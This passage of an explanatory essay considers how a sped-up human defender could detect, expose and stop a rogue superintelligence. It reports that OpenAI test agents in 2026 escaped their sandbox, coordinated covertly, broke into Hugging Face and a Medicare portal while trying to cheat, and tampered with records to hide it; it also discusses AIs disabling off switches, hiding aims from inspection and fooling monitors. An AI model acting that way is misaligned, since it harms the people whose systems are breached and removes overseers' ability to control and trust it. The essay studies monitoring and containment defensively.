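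There would be little warning. Byrnes puts it at two years at most, and a single training run lasting a couple of weeks might produce both the first impressive results and the superintelligence. The developers would probably still be experimenting, so there would be no product, customers or public incidents. Tests would help less than they do now because this kind of AI would keep learning, and could develop a dangerous skill after failing a test for it.

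Byrnes thinks that progress towards the new method comes mainly from researchers who openly publish their experiments with small models. The defender's one advantage in this world would be thinking 1,000 times faster than normal, which is fast enough to read all of these papers, as no ordinary person can. The important paper would be hard to recognise because it would look irrelevant to almost everyone. A defender who understood why it mattered would also be close to knowing how to build the rival. At 1,000 times normal speed, 30 person-years of thought takes 11 days, although the experiments would take longer.

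One objection is that somebody would already have found such a profitable method. Byrnes admits that sudden breakthroughs of this size are rare, but replies that some simple ideas, such as wheels on suitcases, took a surprisingly long time to appear. Another objection is that size, speed and copying could make up for an AI's weaknesses before it reached human level, so its abilities would rise gradually. Byrnes answers that a gradual rise needs some obstacle that is slow to remove. He can't think of one, which is weak evidence that none exists. Sceptics suggest that the obstacle may be testing what an AI has learned. This could take a lot of resources from the start, which would also make the project hard to hide.

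### Years of warning

In the other scenario, AI systems about as capable as people exist for several years before far more capable ones appear, and everybody knows about them. They write software, do research and sometimes misbehave. Researchers can study how misalignment arises while the systems are still too weak to defeat humanity. Companies can also use human-level AI to search their own networks, which would give the defender thousands of assistants.

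The history of games supports this picture more than MIRI's example of a one-year leap in Go suggests. Go programs had been playing reasonably well since around 2009, eight years before AlphaGo Zero. Chess programs could compete with ordinary human players in the 1960s and took about 40 years to become clearly superhuman. General intelligence might not follow the same course, because a program that can do research, unlike a chess program, can help improve itself.

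Recent events also favour the gradual view. Rendall and colleagues note that AI already plays a crucial role in engineering new AI systems, so it is having large effects before it is superintelligent. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, have admitted that their models hacked real-world systems during testing. A defender can learn from these cases.

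People who expect a fast takeoff doubt that the extra years would help much. They think lessons from systems too weak to take over may not apply to the first system that could, because it has options the others lacked. One researcher who disagrees guesses that three years of near-human AI would make a takeover about a third as likely. Both could be right, because a third of a large risk can still be large.

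The two worlds could also arrive one after the other. Language models might cause years of incidents while a small group developed the method that Byrnes expects. Those incidents would lead the defender to watch the largest companies and data centres, but the rival would be somewhere else.

### How long it took to trace an attack in 2026

In the gradual world, we can measure how quickly people react to a signal. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. Some of the AI agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently looking for a way to cheat on the test. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

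| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message for other agents, which OpenAI intended to work separately |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and around this time an OpenAI team notices some of the activity |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the agents, but they let the test continue |
| 5 July | Staff discover a serious breach of an internal system and take it offline |
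| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI starts an investigation |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and connect the attack to OpenAI's agents |

Hugging Face reacted fairly quickly. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to a summary by Philipp Dubach. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face knew an AI system was responsible but not which model powered it.

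Faster thinking can shorten an investigation once the data exists. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI tools did in hours what would usually take days. The commercial models the company tried first blocked its requests because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it had to switch to an openly available model. A person with sped-up thinking could have read the same records without that interruption.

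OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to connect it to its own agents. The attack wasn't public for the first five days. During the other four, each company had part of the evidence. OpenAI's investigators found stolen Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored. When they told Hugging Face, the company confirmed that it had already replaced two of them and said its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server.

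OpenAI spent only about one of those four days investigating the agents, from the alert on 19 July to the discovery on 20 July, and for part of that time it was waiting for Hugging Face to reply. A defender at OpenAI who thought 1,000 times faster but had the same information would have saved less than a day. Access to both companies' records might have saved three days, even for a defender thinking at normal speed.

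The longer delay came before the attack. Around 26 May, 46 days before the agents entered Hugging Face, a team at OpenAI had seen an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. The staff who investigated on 27 June knew about the message board but advised that there was no need to stop the test. The leaders who handled the breach on 5 July did not know about the board or understand its significance. OpenAI had all the data during those weeks. Somebody with time to read every team's reports might have put them together, but would also have had to persuade the staff on duty to stop the test.

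Automatic monitoring would have helped too. OpenAI had programs that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but they weren't running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, though it was judging its own improved system and already knew what to look for. Even so, a modest monitor running during the tests would probably have been more useful than a brilliant investigator who arrived on 16 July.

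Outsiders learned the details on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI made the connection, when Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They had worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. A faster thinker could have read more in that time but would have needed the same permission to enter.

Another delay was reportedly longer. An OpenAI agent reportedly entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI reportedly learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the entry. If those dates are right, OpenAI did not know about the entry for at least six weeks. Faster thinking could have shortened that period only if the defender had already been searching OpenAI's records.

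A superintelligence would probably be harder to detect than these agents were. Some of them tried to tamper with their records to hide their cheating, but they wrote about it openly in their reasoning. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. If the next agents also conceal their reasoning, detecting them will take longer than it did in 2026.

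### Eleven suspects

More monitoring also produces more false alarms. Suppose that 200 AI projects are under way and exactly one is dangerous. A test catches a dangerous project 95% of the time and wrongly flags a safe one 5% of the time. On average it flags 0.95 dangerous projects and 199 × 0.05 = 9.95 safe ones. The chance that any particular flagged project is the dangerous one is therefore

0.95 / (0.95 + 9.95) ≈ 9%.

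This figure greatly understates how useful the test is, because the test cuts 200 suspects to about 11. The defender can then apply a second test to those 11, and a third to whatever remains. In Byrnes's world the starting number is far larger, so the defender has to repeat the same test more often.

| Tests failed in a row | Chance the project is dangerous, out of 200 | Chance the project is dangerous, out of 20,000 | Chance the dangerous project fails them all |
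|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0.1% | 95% |
| 2 | 64% | 2% | 90% |
| 3 | 97% | 26% | 86% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 87% | 81% |

The last column shows the drawback of running more tests to be more certain. Each further test gives the dangerous project another chance to pass and drop off the list.

The table also assumes that the tests are independent. Four tests that all look for unusual electricity use count as one test, because all four will wrongly flag a project that has an innocent reason for its high use. A defender could use extra thinking time to invent tests that give false alarms for different reasons, such as one based on purchases and another on the system's behaviour. This is a good use of speed because a better combination of tests can replace weeks of collecting more data of the same kind.

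A rival that hides would make the test even less reliable. If it could lower its chance of being caught from 95% to 5%, the test would flag it no more often than a safe project. A flagged project would then have the same one-in-200 chance of being dangerous as any other. The defender might not notice that the test had stopped working, because the test would still flag about ten projects.

How sure the defender has to be depends on what happens to a flagged project. If the response is a short pause, it may be sensible to pause all 11 and accept that at least ten are harmless. OpenAI has adopted a rule of this sort for its own systems. Staff are expected to pause any activity that sets off a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. At 1,000 times normal speed, those 30 minutes would give the defender three weeks to examine the alert. That could prevent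 many unnecessary pauses if the relevant records were already available. A record belonging to another company would probably not arrive in time.

### Why no test can be perfect

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) argues that no general method can examine a rival's code and prove what it will do, so a defender could not always replace probabilities with proof. The argument relies on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do this correctly for every program. If one could, a programmer could write a program that ran the procedure on its own code and then did the opposite of what the procedure predicted.

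Suppose somebody had a perfect harm-checker, which could always determine whether running a given program on a given input would hurt people. To find out whether any program *T* halts, they could write a new program that first runs *T* in isolation, where it can't affect anything, and then does something harmful. The new program would do harm exactly when *T* halts, so checking it for harm would reveal whether *T* halts. The harm-checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no perfect harm-checker can exist.

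Alfonseca and colleagues add that recognising a superintelligence is impossible in the same sense. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Thinking faster doesn't help, because the proof applies to procedures of any speed.

The theorem rules out only a method that always gives the right answer for every possible program. Many particular programs are easy to judge, such as one that prints "hello" and stops. Engineers also prove that some programs are correct, for example in train scheduling, by writing them in a restricted form that makes proof possible. The theorem doesn't apply to a checker that may return "don't know". A cautious operator could refuse to run anything that such a checker had not cleared, though this would also block many harmless programs.

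Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the "busy beaver" problem, which also shows how far patient work can go. A busy beaver is the machine that writes the most symbols before stopping, among all simple machines of a given size. No general procedure can identify busy beavers. When their paper appeared, about 40 of the machines with five working states remained unresolved. The Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, settled all of them in 2024. The six-state problem is still out of reach, and one six-state machine writes more than 10¹⁸²⁶⁷ symbols before it stops.

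Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that proofs about restricted programs could help with a superintelligence, because it would have to be able to run any program and respond to anything in the world. This is a serious practical difficulty, but an ordinary phone can also run any program, and they acknowledge that people use phones every day without a proof that they are safe. They leave open whether people could have similar practical confidence in a superintelligence.

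The defender has an easier task than the harm-checker in one respect, because they judge only one agent at a time and can use evidence besides its code. If an agent has secretly copied itself to other companies' computers and lied about it, the defender can justify stopping it without a mathematical proof. Clearing the other 199 projects is harder, since a project that has passed every test so far could still be the dangerous one.

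## Winning other people's help

Even a defender with good evidence that a particular agent is dangerous needs other people to act on it. A judge or minister has to authorise a shutdown, a technician has to enter the data centre, and a company or government has to pay. If the plan depends on an experiment, people in a laboratory have to run it. The defender also needs a critic, because someone who has thought about one problem alone for subjective years may have been wrong since the first week.

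Copies of the defender would be the quickest helpers to recruit. They would talk at the defender's pace but could do only the thinking part of the work.

| Need | What copies could supply | What they could not supply |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Draft orders and legal arguments | A signature that people have to obey |
| Physical access | Instructions by telephone | Someone to walk in and pull out a cable |
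| Money | Very little | A budget |
| Laboratory work | Designs for experiments, analysis of results | Hands, equipment and quicker experiments |
| A check on mistakes | A second look for slips | A view of the errors they all share |

Copies would make the money problem worse, since each one would need its own expensive computers.

### Copies as colleagues

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that copies of one emulated person could cooperate unusually well. Operators would save the emulation when it was rested and alert. They would then test copies of the saved version in staged situations, and examine the software, until they knew where its loyalties lay. Every later copy would start with the same loyalties. After a limited time, the operators would delete each working copy and start a fresh one, before experience could change its values.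 Because the copies would share the same aims, they would not need contracts or courts to stop them cheating each other.

The arrangement requires copies that accept deletion. Shulman thinks some people would, because they believe survival consists of psychological continuity. To them, being deleted and restored from last night's copy is no worse than forgetting an evening's drinking. He cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. But the philosophers weren't facing deletion when they answered, and a copy that had agreed to it might change its mind as the time approached.

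Deletion also destroys whatever the copy has learned, apart from its notes. That is acceptable after an hour of searching a company's logs, but it doesn't suit the 18 months of connected thinking in the example plan. At least one version of the defender therefore has to keep its memories and risk changing.

Copies of the defender are weakest as critics. Suppose the defender has a 30% chance of overlooking a certain flaw, 15% through carelessness and 15% because of a false belief. A second copy cuts the risk to about 18%, but adding more copies can't bring it below 15%, because they all hold the same belief. A single outsider who is just as likely to miss the flaw, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the defender's, cuts it to 9%. But the outsider would take a thousand times longer to read the plan.

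### Choosing whom to approach

In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard had a similar problem. He feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb, and his first idea was to warn Belgium, whose colony in the Congo had the best uranium. Albert Einstein knew the Belgian royal family, so Szilard and a colleague drove out to see him on 12 July. Einstein had not thought of a nuclear chain reaction, but he agreed to help. A friend of Szilard's then suggested going through Alexander Sachs, an economist who could speak to President Roosevelt in person. Szilard dictated a letter to the president, and the stenographer later recalled being sure that she was working for a nut. Sachs wanted a more prestigious name than Szilard's on the letter, so Einstein signed it.

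A fast thinker could do much of this planning in an afternoon. They could read officials' speeches, work out who has the power to give which order, and find the people those officials listen to, but they couldn't make a stranger trust them any sooner. An emulation would have an even harder time than Szilard, because an official who receives a message from software claiming to be a person has good reason to suspect a trick. The best first allies are probably the defender's own operators, who can vouch for it, followed by the company whose computers the rival is using, because that company can switch them off without a new law.

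### Proving the threat

While waiting for a meeting, the defender could prepare an answer to every objection and practise on copies playing sceptical ministers. The speed-up might help even more during the meeting.

The best evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that researchers at Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) released in June 2026 and later revised. It reports four experiments, with 18,978 typed conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human without being told which, and rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

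| Human persuaders | Change in opinion compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

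The debaters, who included four world champions, helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a £1,000 prize. For the coaching, they spent another eight hours practising with the AI that had beaten them and reading what it would have said in their place. Their improvement after the coaching was small enough to be due to chance.

Speed mattered much more. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and the number of claims strongly predicted how far people's opinions moved.

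The defender would share this advantage. At five times normal speed, someone who wrote like the debaters would need about 100 seconds for a 294-word reply. At seven times, they could write about 240 words a minute, roughly as fast as most people read. At higher speeds, the reader couldn't keep up. The experiment changed length and pace together, so we can't tell how much each contributes. It also prevented people from pasting in prepared answers, which the defender could do however fast they think.

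In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with the control group, those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more, and those who talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation. The AI's effect on political opinions shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The defender would therefore have to keep talking to allies for as long as the plan needed them.

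None of this measures how a government decides. The participants were paid volunteers with little at stake, whereas a minister asked to close a country's data centres has advisers, lawyers and a lot to lose.

A rival could have the same advantage and be less scrupulous. In the experiments, the total number of claims was a better predictor of persuasion than the number of accurate claims, and people mostly couldn't tell which claims were false. In Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, says he expects a superintelligence to be good at strategy, persuasion and manipulation. The rival's task would also be easier, because it would only have to make officials hesitate. One defence is to rely on people the officials already know. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only strangers, and they caution that AI's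 lead may not hold against people the audience trusts.

### Agreeing on a plan and keeping it secret

Allies who believe the warning may still have goals of their own. A government that learns how powerful the superintelligence is might try to capture it instead of stopping it. Einstein's letter helped start an American bomb project, and he said in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail to build a bomb. Governments may also refuse to stop their own AI projects unless they can check that others have stopped too.

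The defender could quickly draft an agreement and anticipate each side's objections, but the governments would still have to negotiate it. To check compliance, Shulman suggests joint inspection teams of emulations that each side trusts. Both sides could examine the software the inspectors run on, and every inspector could raise the alarm independently. The inspectors' messages would be short and public so that they could not contain hidden codes. The operators would regularly return the inspectors to an earlier saved version so that they would not remember a country's secrets. This would require at least one emulated person whom each side trusted, but in the scenario there may be only one emulation.

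Allies also have to hide the plan from an agent that may be reading their email. They could meet in person and carry documents on paper, but the defender runs on computers and can't attend without an electronic link. If a courier took a day to bring each reply, a defender thinking at 1,000 times normal speed would experience each wait as about 2.7 years.

Every extra ally makes a leak more likely. If each has a 2% chance of leaking in any month, three people have an 83% chance of keeping a secret for three months, but thirty people have only a 16% chance. Authorities may respond to this risk by excluding people, possibly including the one who raised the alarm. Einstein warned Roosevelt about the atomic bomb in 1939, but in July 1940 the US Army refused him clearance to work on it because it considered him a security risk.

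### How long governments take

The example plan allowed three months for winning help. Einstein's letter took much longer to produce a decision to build the bomb.

| Date | Event | Time since the letter |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 1939 | Date on the letter | |
| 15 August 1939 | Szilard gives the letter to Sachs | 13 days |
| 11 October 1939 | Sachs meets Roosevelt | 70 days |
| 21 October 1939 | A government committee on uranium meets for the first time | 80 days |
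| January 1942 | Roosevelt gives tentative approval to build a bomb | 29 months |
| 13 August 1942 | The army sets up the Manhattan District to run the project | 3 years |

Germany invaded Poland while Sachs was trying to get an appointment with Roosevelt. According to the US Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter (1939)*, Roosevelt was noncommittal at their first meeting and worried about finding the money. Sachs spent a sleepless night wondering what to say and returned for breakfast the next day. He persuaded Roosevelt with a story about Napoleon sending away an inventor who had offered him steamships for invading England. A defender thinking at 1,000 times normal speed would have had the equivalent of more than a year to think of that story during a ten-hour night.

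The committee's first grant was only $6,000. At the time, physicists thought a chain reaction would need tons of uranium. In March 1940 two physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a bomb might need less than 10 kilograms of the right kind of uranium, light enough for an aircraft to carry. A fast thinker might have made that calculation before Einstein signed his letter, and including it would have made the letter much stronger. But American approval still came 22 months after Frisch and Peierls's memorandum. Another British study (the MAUD Report) and the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor came first, according to the Department of Energy's *Early Government Support*. Having the calculation in time for the letter would have saved at most seven of the 29 months between the letter and approval, or about a quarter.

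The response to AI in 2026 was quicker but much weaker. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research, but did not ask for a pause (quoted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They explained that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. That September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and global cooperation.

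On 29 September, 63 days after the open letter, President Trump and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president said the administration preferred to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

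In October Trump announced a task force to keep America ahead in superintelligence. He did not share the fear that AI could escape control, and said nobody could slow its development, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). The task force met the companies on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027.

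The last of those dates is 187 days after the open letter, about six months into a seven-month deadline. Outside audits might help detect a dangerous agent, but neither the audits nor the internal standards would give governments a way to slow every company at once, which the signatories had asked for.

Earlier in 2026, Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* described the mismatch by comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. But governments can move quickly when a danger is obvious and they already know what to do about it. Roosevelt took 29 months to approve the atomic bomb, but he signed the declaration of war on Japan the day after Pearl Harbor.

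### Showing the danger safely

The defender wants to make the danger equally obvious without waiting for a disaster. One proposal is to get a kind of confession from a contained copy of the AI. Researchers would first learn to read how the AI stores its beliefs by looking for familiar patterns in them. For example, if the beliefs describe something that is above both the land and the sea and is the same colour as the sea, it is probably the sky. Each item they identified would make the next one easier to identify.

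The researchers would then find the process the AI uses to ask itself questions, and insert their own. They might ask how many people would exist in a thousand years if the AI had free access to the internet tomorrow. They would define a person by the shape and chemistry of a skeleton, so that the answer would not depend on what the AI means by "human". If the AI predicted that almost nobody would be left, the researchers could take the answer to world leaders.

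The method doesn't exist yet, and it could miss a dangerous AI or wrongly implicate a safe one. An AI that expected the inspection might fill most of its memory with harmless beliefs and hide its real aims in a small part that nobody could read. A low number might also have an innocent explanation, such as people having chosen to live in some other form. The method couldn't prove an AI safe, but the proposal only requires it to produce a clear confession some of the time.

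A speed-up would help someone design the questions and interpret the stored beliefs, but it would not help a president judge whether the translation was right. Separate teams could decode the AI and compare their answers, but that would take weeks or months at normal speed. The rival's developers would also have to hand over a copy, and everyone involved would have to keep the copy from escaping.

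The attack on Hugging Face was an accidental demonstration, and it convinced some people. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced the company to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called such behaviour a "warning shot" in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), but Trump still opposed slowing down in the autumn. Sceptics might dismiss a staged demonstration more easily than a real attack, because they could claim that the researchers had arranged the result.

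### If nobody believes the warning

In July 1945 Szilard and other scientists on the bomb project petitioned President Truman to tell Japan the terms of surrender, and give it a chance to accept them, before using atomic weapons. Seventy scientists signed, but the petition never got through the chain of command to Truman. Szilard was now inside the project and had many more supporters than in 1939, but this time he was asking the government to hold back a weapon it already had. The defender's request would be more like the 1945 petition than the 1939 request.

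A defender who can't persuade a government to shut down an AI project could ask for something that takes less convincing, such as a few hours' access to one company's logs or a short pause while somebody checks an alert. Even a sceptical official might agree, because a mistake would do little harm. The results might then support a larger request. But each round takes calendar time, and the rival could be getting stronger in the meantime.

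The defender could also publish the evidence. That might reach somebody willing to act, but the rival would see it too, and false alarms would make later warnings harder to believe. If the rival did visible damage before passing the danger threshold, people who had ignored the warning might change their minds within hours. It would help if the defender had already given them written instructions naming the machines to disconnect and the people able to do it.

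The last option is to act without permission. A defender who broke into the rival's computers would save months of persuasion, but would bypass the checks meant to stop an enhanced person from taking power. Officials would see two powerful minds attacking computer systems and might not know which one to stop.

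## Stopping the agent once it is found

How hard the rival is to stop depends mainly on how far it has spread. A technician with access to the power supply may be able to shut it down if it runs in one building, but if it has copied itself around the world, it might keep running even after the defender shuts down every building they know about. The times in the table are rough guesses.

| How far the rival has got | What people can do | Who has to agree | Calendar time | Damage |
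|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still in development | Halt the project | The developer, or a government that can compel it | Hours for one willing company, months or years for a worldwide halt | Lost research and income |
| Running in one known place | Switch it off | Whoever controls the power and the network | Minutes to hours | Interrupted service for other customers |
| Spread to many places | Disable every copy | Governments and network operators in many countries | Days to begin, unknown to finish | Severe, possibly catastrophic |
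| Spread, but weaker than everyone else combined | Outgrow it | Most owners of large computers | Years | Repeated attacks |
| Too strong to remove | Deter it or bargain with it | The rival as well as people | As long as it exists | Lost resources and freedom |

### Halting its development

The rival is easiest to stop before it is finished. Its developer can end the training run, secure the stored copies and let outsiders check that nobody restarts the work. A company can do this without a law requiring it, and OpenAI paused training after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

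Halting a single project is enough only if the defender has identified the right one and nobody else is close behind. Otherwise the halt has to cover every project that could produce a superintelligence, and the main governments have to agree to it and inspect each other's data centres. A halt that broad may still be better than the alternative. Barnett and Scher (2025) argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that catastrophe is likely if AI development continues on its present course.

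American experts have doubted that their government would do anything so drastic. In early 2025, RAND, a large American policy research organisation, questioned 24 specialists for *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*. Over three rounds, the specialists assessed 11 kinds of legal and policy measure. They had little optimism about most of them and became more sceptical as the rounds went on. RAND concluded that comprehensive federal action was unlikely in the near term. The incidents of 2026 might have changed some of these opinions, but the accord that followed them was only voluntary.

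The defender would at least have a legal argument. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They base this on the right to life and the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delay when the harm could be irreversible. This could give a willing government the justification it needs to act, though a reluctant one could reply that lawyers still disagree about what the principle requires.

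An early rival may also have a reason not to design a more capable successor. The successor might not share its goals, so the rival would have to solve its own version of the alignment problem in secret. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes a hypothetical language model that considers this too risky and escapes instead. Such a rival might stay near human ability for longer, which would leave more time to stop it. But it would also have a strong motive to leave the developer's computers early, when a halt would otherwise still have worked.

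### Switching it off in one place

If the rival is running in one known data centre, the operator has to cut the centre's power and network connections before the rival can copy itself elsewhere. Investigators then have to find out whether it had already done so. The operator can act alone if it believes the warning, but if it refuses, the defender needs a court or a government to overrule it. Shutting down the whole centre may cut other customers off from their websites, payments or medical records for a while, so disconnecting one section of the network is better if the rival is confined to that section.

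However fast the rival thinks, it can't copy itself to another site faster than the network allows. If its files take up one terabyte, sending them takes about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit connection and about 22 hours over a 100-megabit one. Engineers could therefore gain most of a day by restricting outgoing traffic before the rival had any sign that it had been found. To a defender thinking at 1,000 times normal speed, 13 minutes would feel like nine days, but a technician would still have only 13 minutes to reach the switch. The restriction has to cover every route out of the building, and a rival that could send a smaller version of itself would need less time.

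The European Union's AI Act requires mechanisms that can safely deactivate certain AI systems. Druzin and colleagues say it is debatable whether such measures work in practice. An off switch works only if the agent has not disabled it or persuaded somebody not to use it. An agent with almost any long-term goal has a reason to try, because it can't pursue the goal once it is off.

### Removing every copy

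A rival with copies in many places is much harder to remove, even if each copy is easy to delete. Suppose investigators have a 99% chance of finding and deleting any given copy, independently of the others. They would then have a 90% chance of removing all of 10 copies and a 37% chance of removing all of 100. With 1,000 copies, the chance would be about 1 in 23,000.

Investigators could keep removing copies, but the surviving ones may be spreading. The next table shows how long it takes to reduce 1,000 copies to about one. In the middle column, the number of copies doubles each day before investigators remove their share.

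| Share of copies removed each day | If the copies double every day | If the copies can't spread |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Never, because the number keeps growing | 14 days |
| 60% | 31 days | 8 days |
| 90% | 4 days | 3 days |

Preventing the rival from spreading therefore helps most when investigators are slow. Investigators who find only 40% of the copies a day would need two weeks to find them all if the rival couldn't spread, and would never find them all if it could.

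Governments would first have to realise what they were fighting. In one of RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants played senior security officials advising the American president during a worldwide cyberattack. They did not learn until the second turn, about a week later in the game, that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. RAND concluded that identifying the attacker was a key need for an international response. The designers chose the length of the delay, so it doesn't show how long identification would really take. But if a misaligned AI doubled its number of copies every day, it would have 128 times as many after a week.

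### RAND's three last resorts

Another RAND study, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread across the world and was about to cause a catastrophe. The options it covers are shutting down the internet, releasing AI tools to fight the rogue AI, and destroying electronics with nuclear explosions in space.

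An internet shutdown would stop the copies from spreading and coordinating. The US government could try to make internet companies stop directing traffic between networks, but most of the largest backbone providers are probably based abroad. It could also try to shut down the directory that converts website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the twelve organisations that run the top level of this directory have their headquarters in the United States. However, records stored around the internet would keep most websites reachable for about a day. A more serious problem is that an AI could bypass the directory by using the numerical addresses directly.

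Physically cutting the connections would be more thorough, but there are over 1,000 exchange points and 600 existing or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. A complete disconnection would need thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and satellites and private cables would still carry some data. Banks, hospitals, power stations and emergency services also depend on the internet. Vermeer points out that a shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every infected machine and organise this without the internet.

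AI tools could do some of the removal. One kind, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needed. Another, "hunter/killer AI", would find copies of the rogue AI and delete them. A hunter would have a clear advantage, since its makers could give it entire data centres while the rogue AI had to steal computing power from scattered machines. But a hunter might need as much independence as its target to win, and it might then escape control too.

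The nuclear option would use electromagnetic pulses, which create damaging voltages in wires on the ground. A single explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. Vermeer calculates that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with gaps of unknown length between them. Four things would have to be true for this to make sense:

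- The pulses would have to destroy the right electronics, although a windowless building with metal walls reduces their strength tenfold and data centres may be well shielded.
- The United States would need enough suitable warheads and missiles.
- The attack would have to hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to keep fighting it.
- Other nuclear powers would have to refrain from retaliating against what would look exactly like a first strike.

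Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all four would hold. He considers AI tools the most promising of the three options, but also the most speculative. A combined plan might be to use the tools first, then shut down the internet to limit further spread, and use nuclear pulses only if everything else failed. Even that might not be enough, so he stresses prevention and planning with other countries before a crisis.

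Some of this pessimism comes from the study's exclusion of local measures and anything that requires long negotiations. A defender who started early could use the months of waiting to prepare both. The written shutdown instructions would have to cover networks in many countries and work without email. Preparing these instructions would be the defender's main contribution, since thinking faster would not put more technicians at the exchange points.

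### Staying stronger than the rival

If people can't remove the rival, they might still be able to stay stronger than it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made this idea precise in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people of similar size has an equivalent strategy that would gain them about as much influence.

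The name comes from a proof about certain symmetrical games in which an extra move never hurts. The proof shows that the second player can't have a strategy that always wins, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy, and both players can't win. In the equivalent argument for AI, suppose people control 99% of the world's resources and the rival controls 1%. People can divide into 99 groups, each as strong as the rival, and each group can copy whatever the rival does. On average, people should then end up with 99% of the influence. They could do better by working together to shut the rival down.

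A sped-up person could help here, because they would have far more time than anyone else to work out what the rival was doing and how to imitate it. But the argument requires people to have AI that they can trust and that thinks about as well as the rival. If they haven't solved the alignment problem, they won't have such an AI, and the rival can think of things that they can't. The sped-up person may be the nearest thing they have to one.

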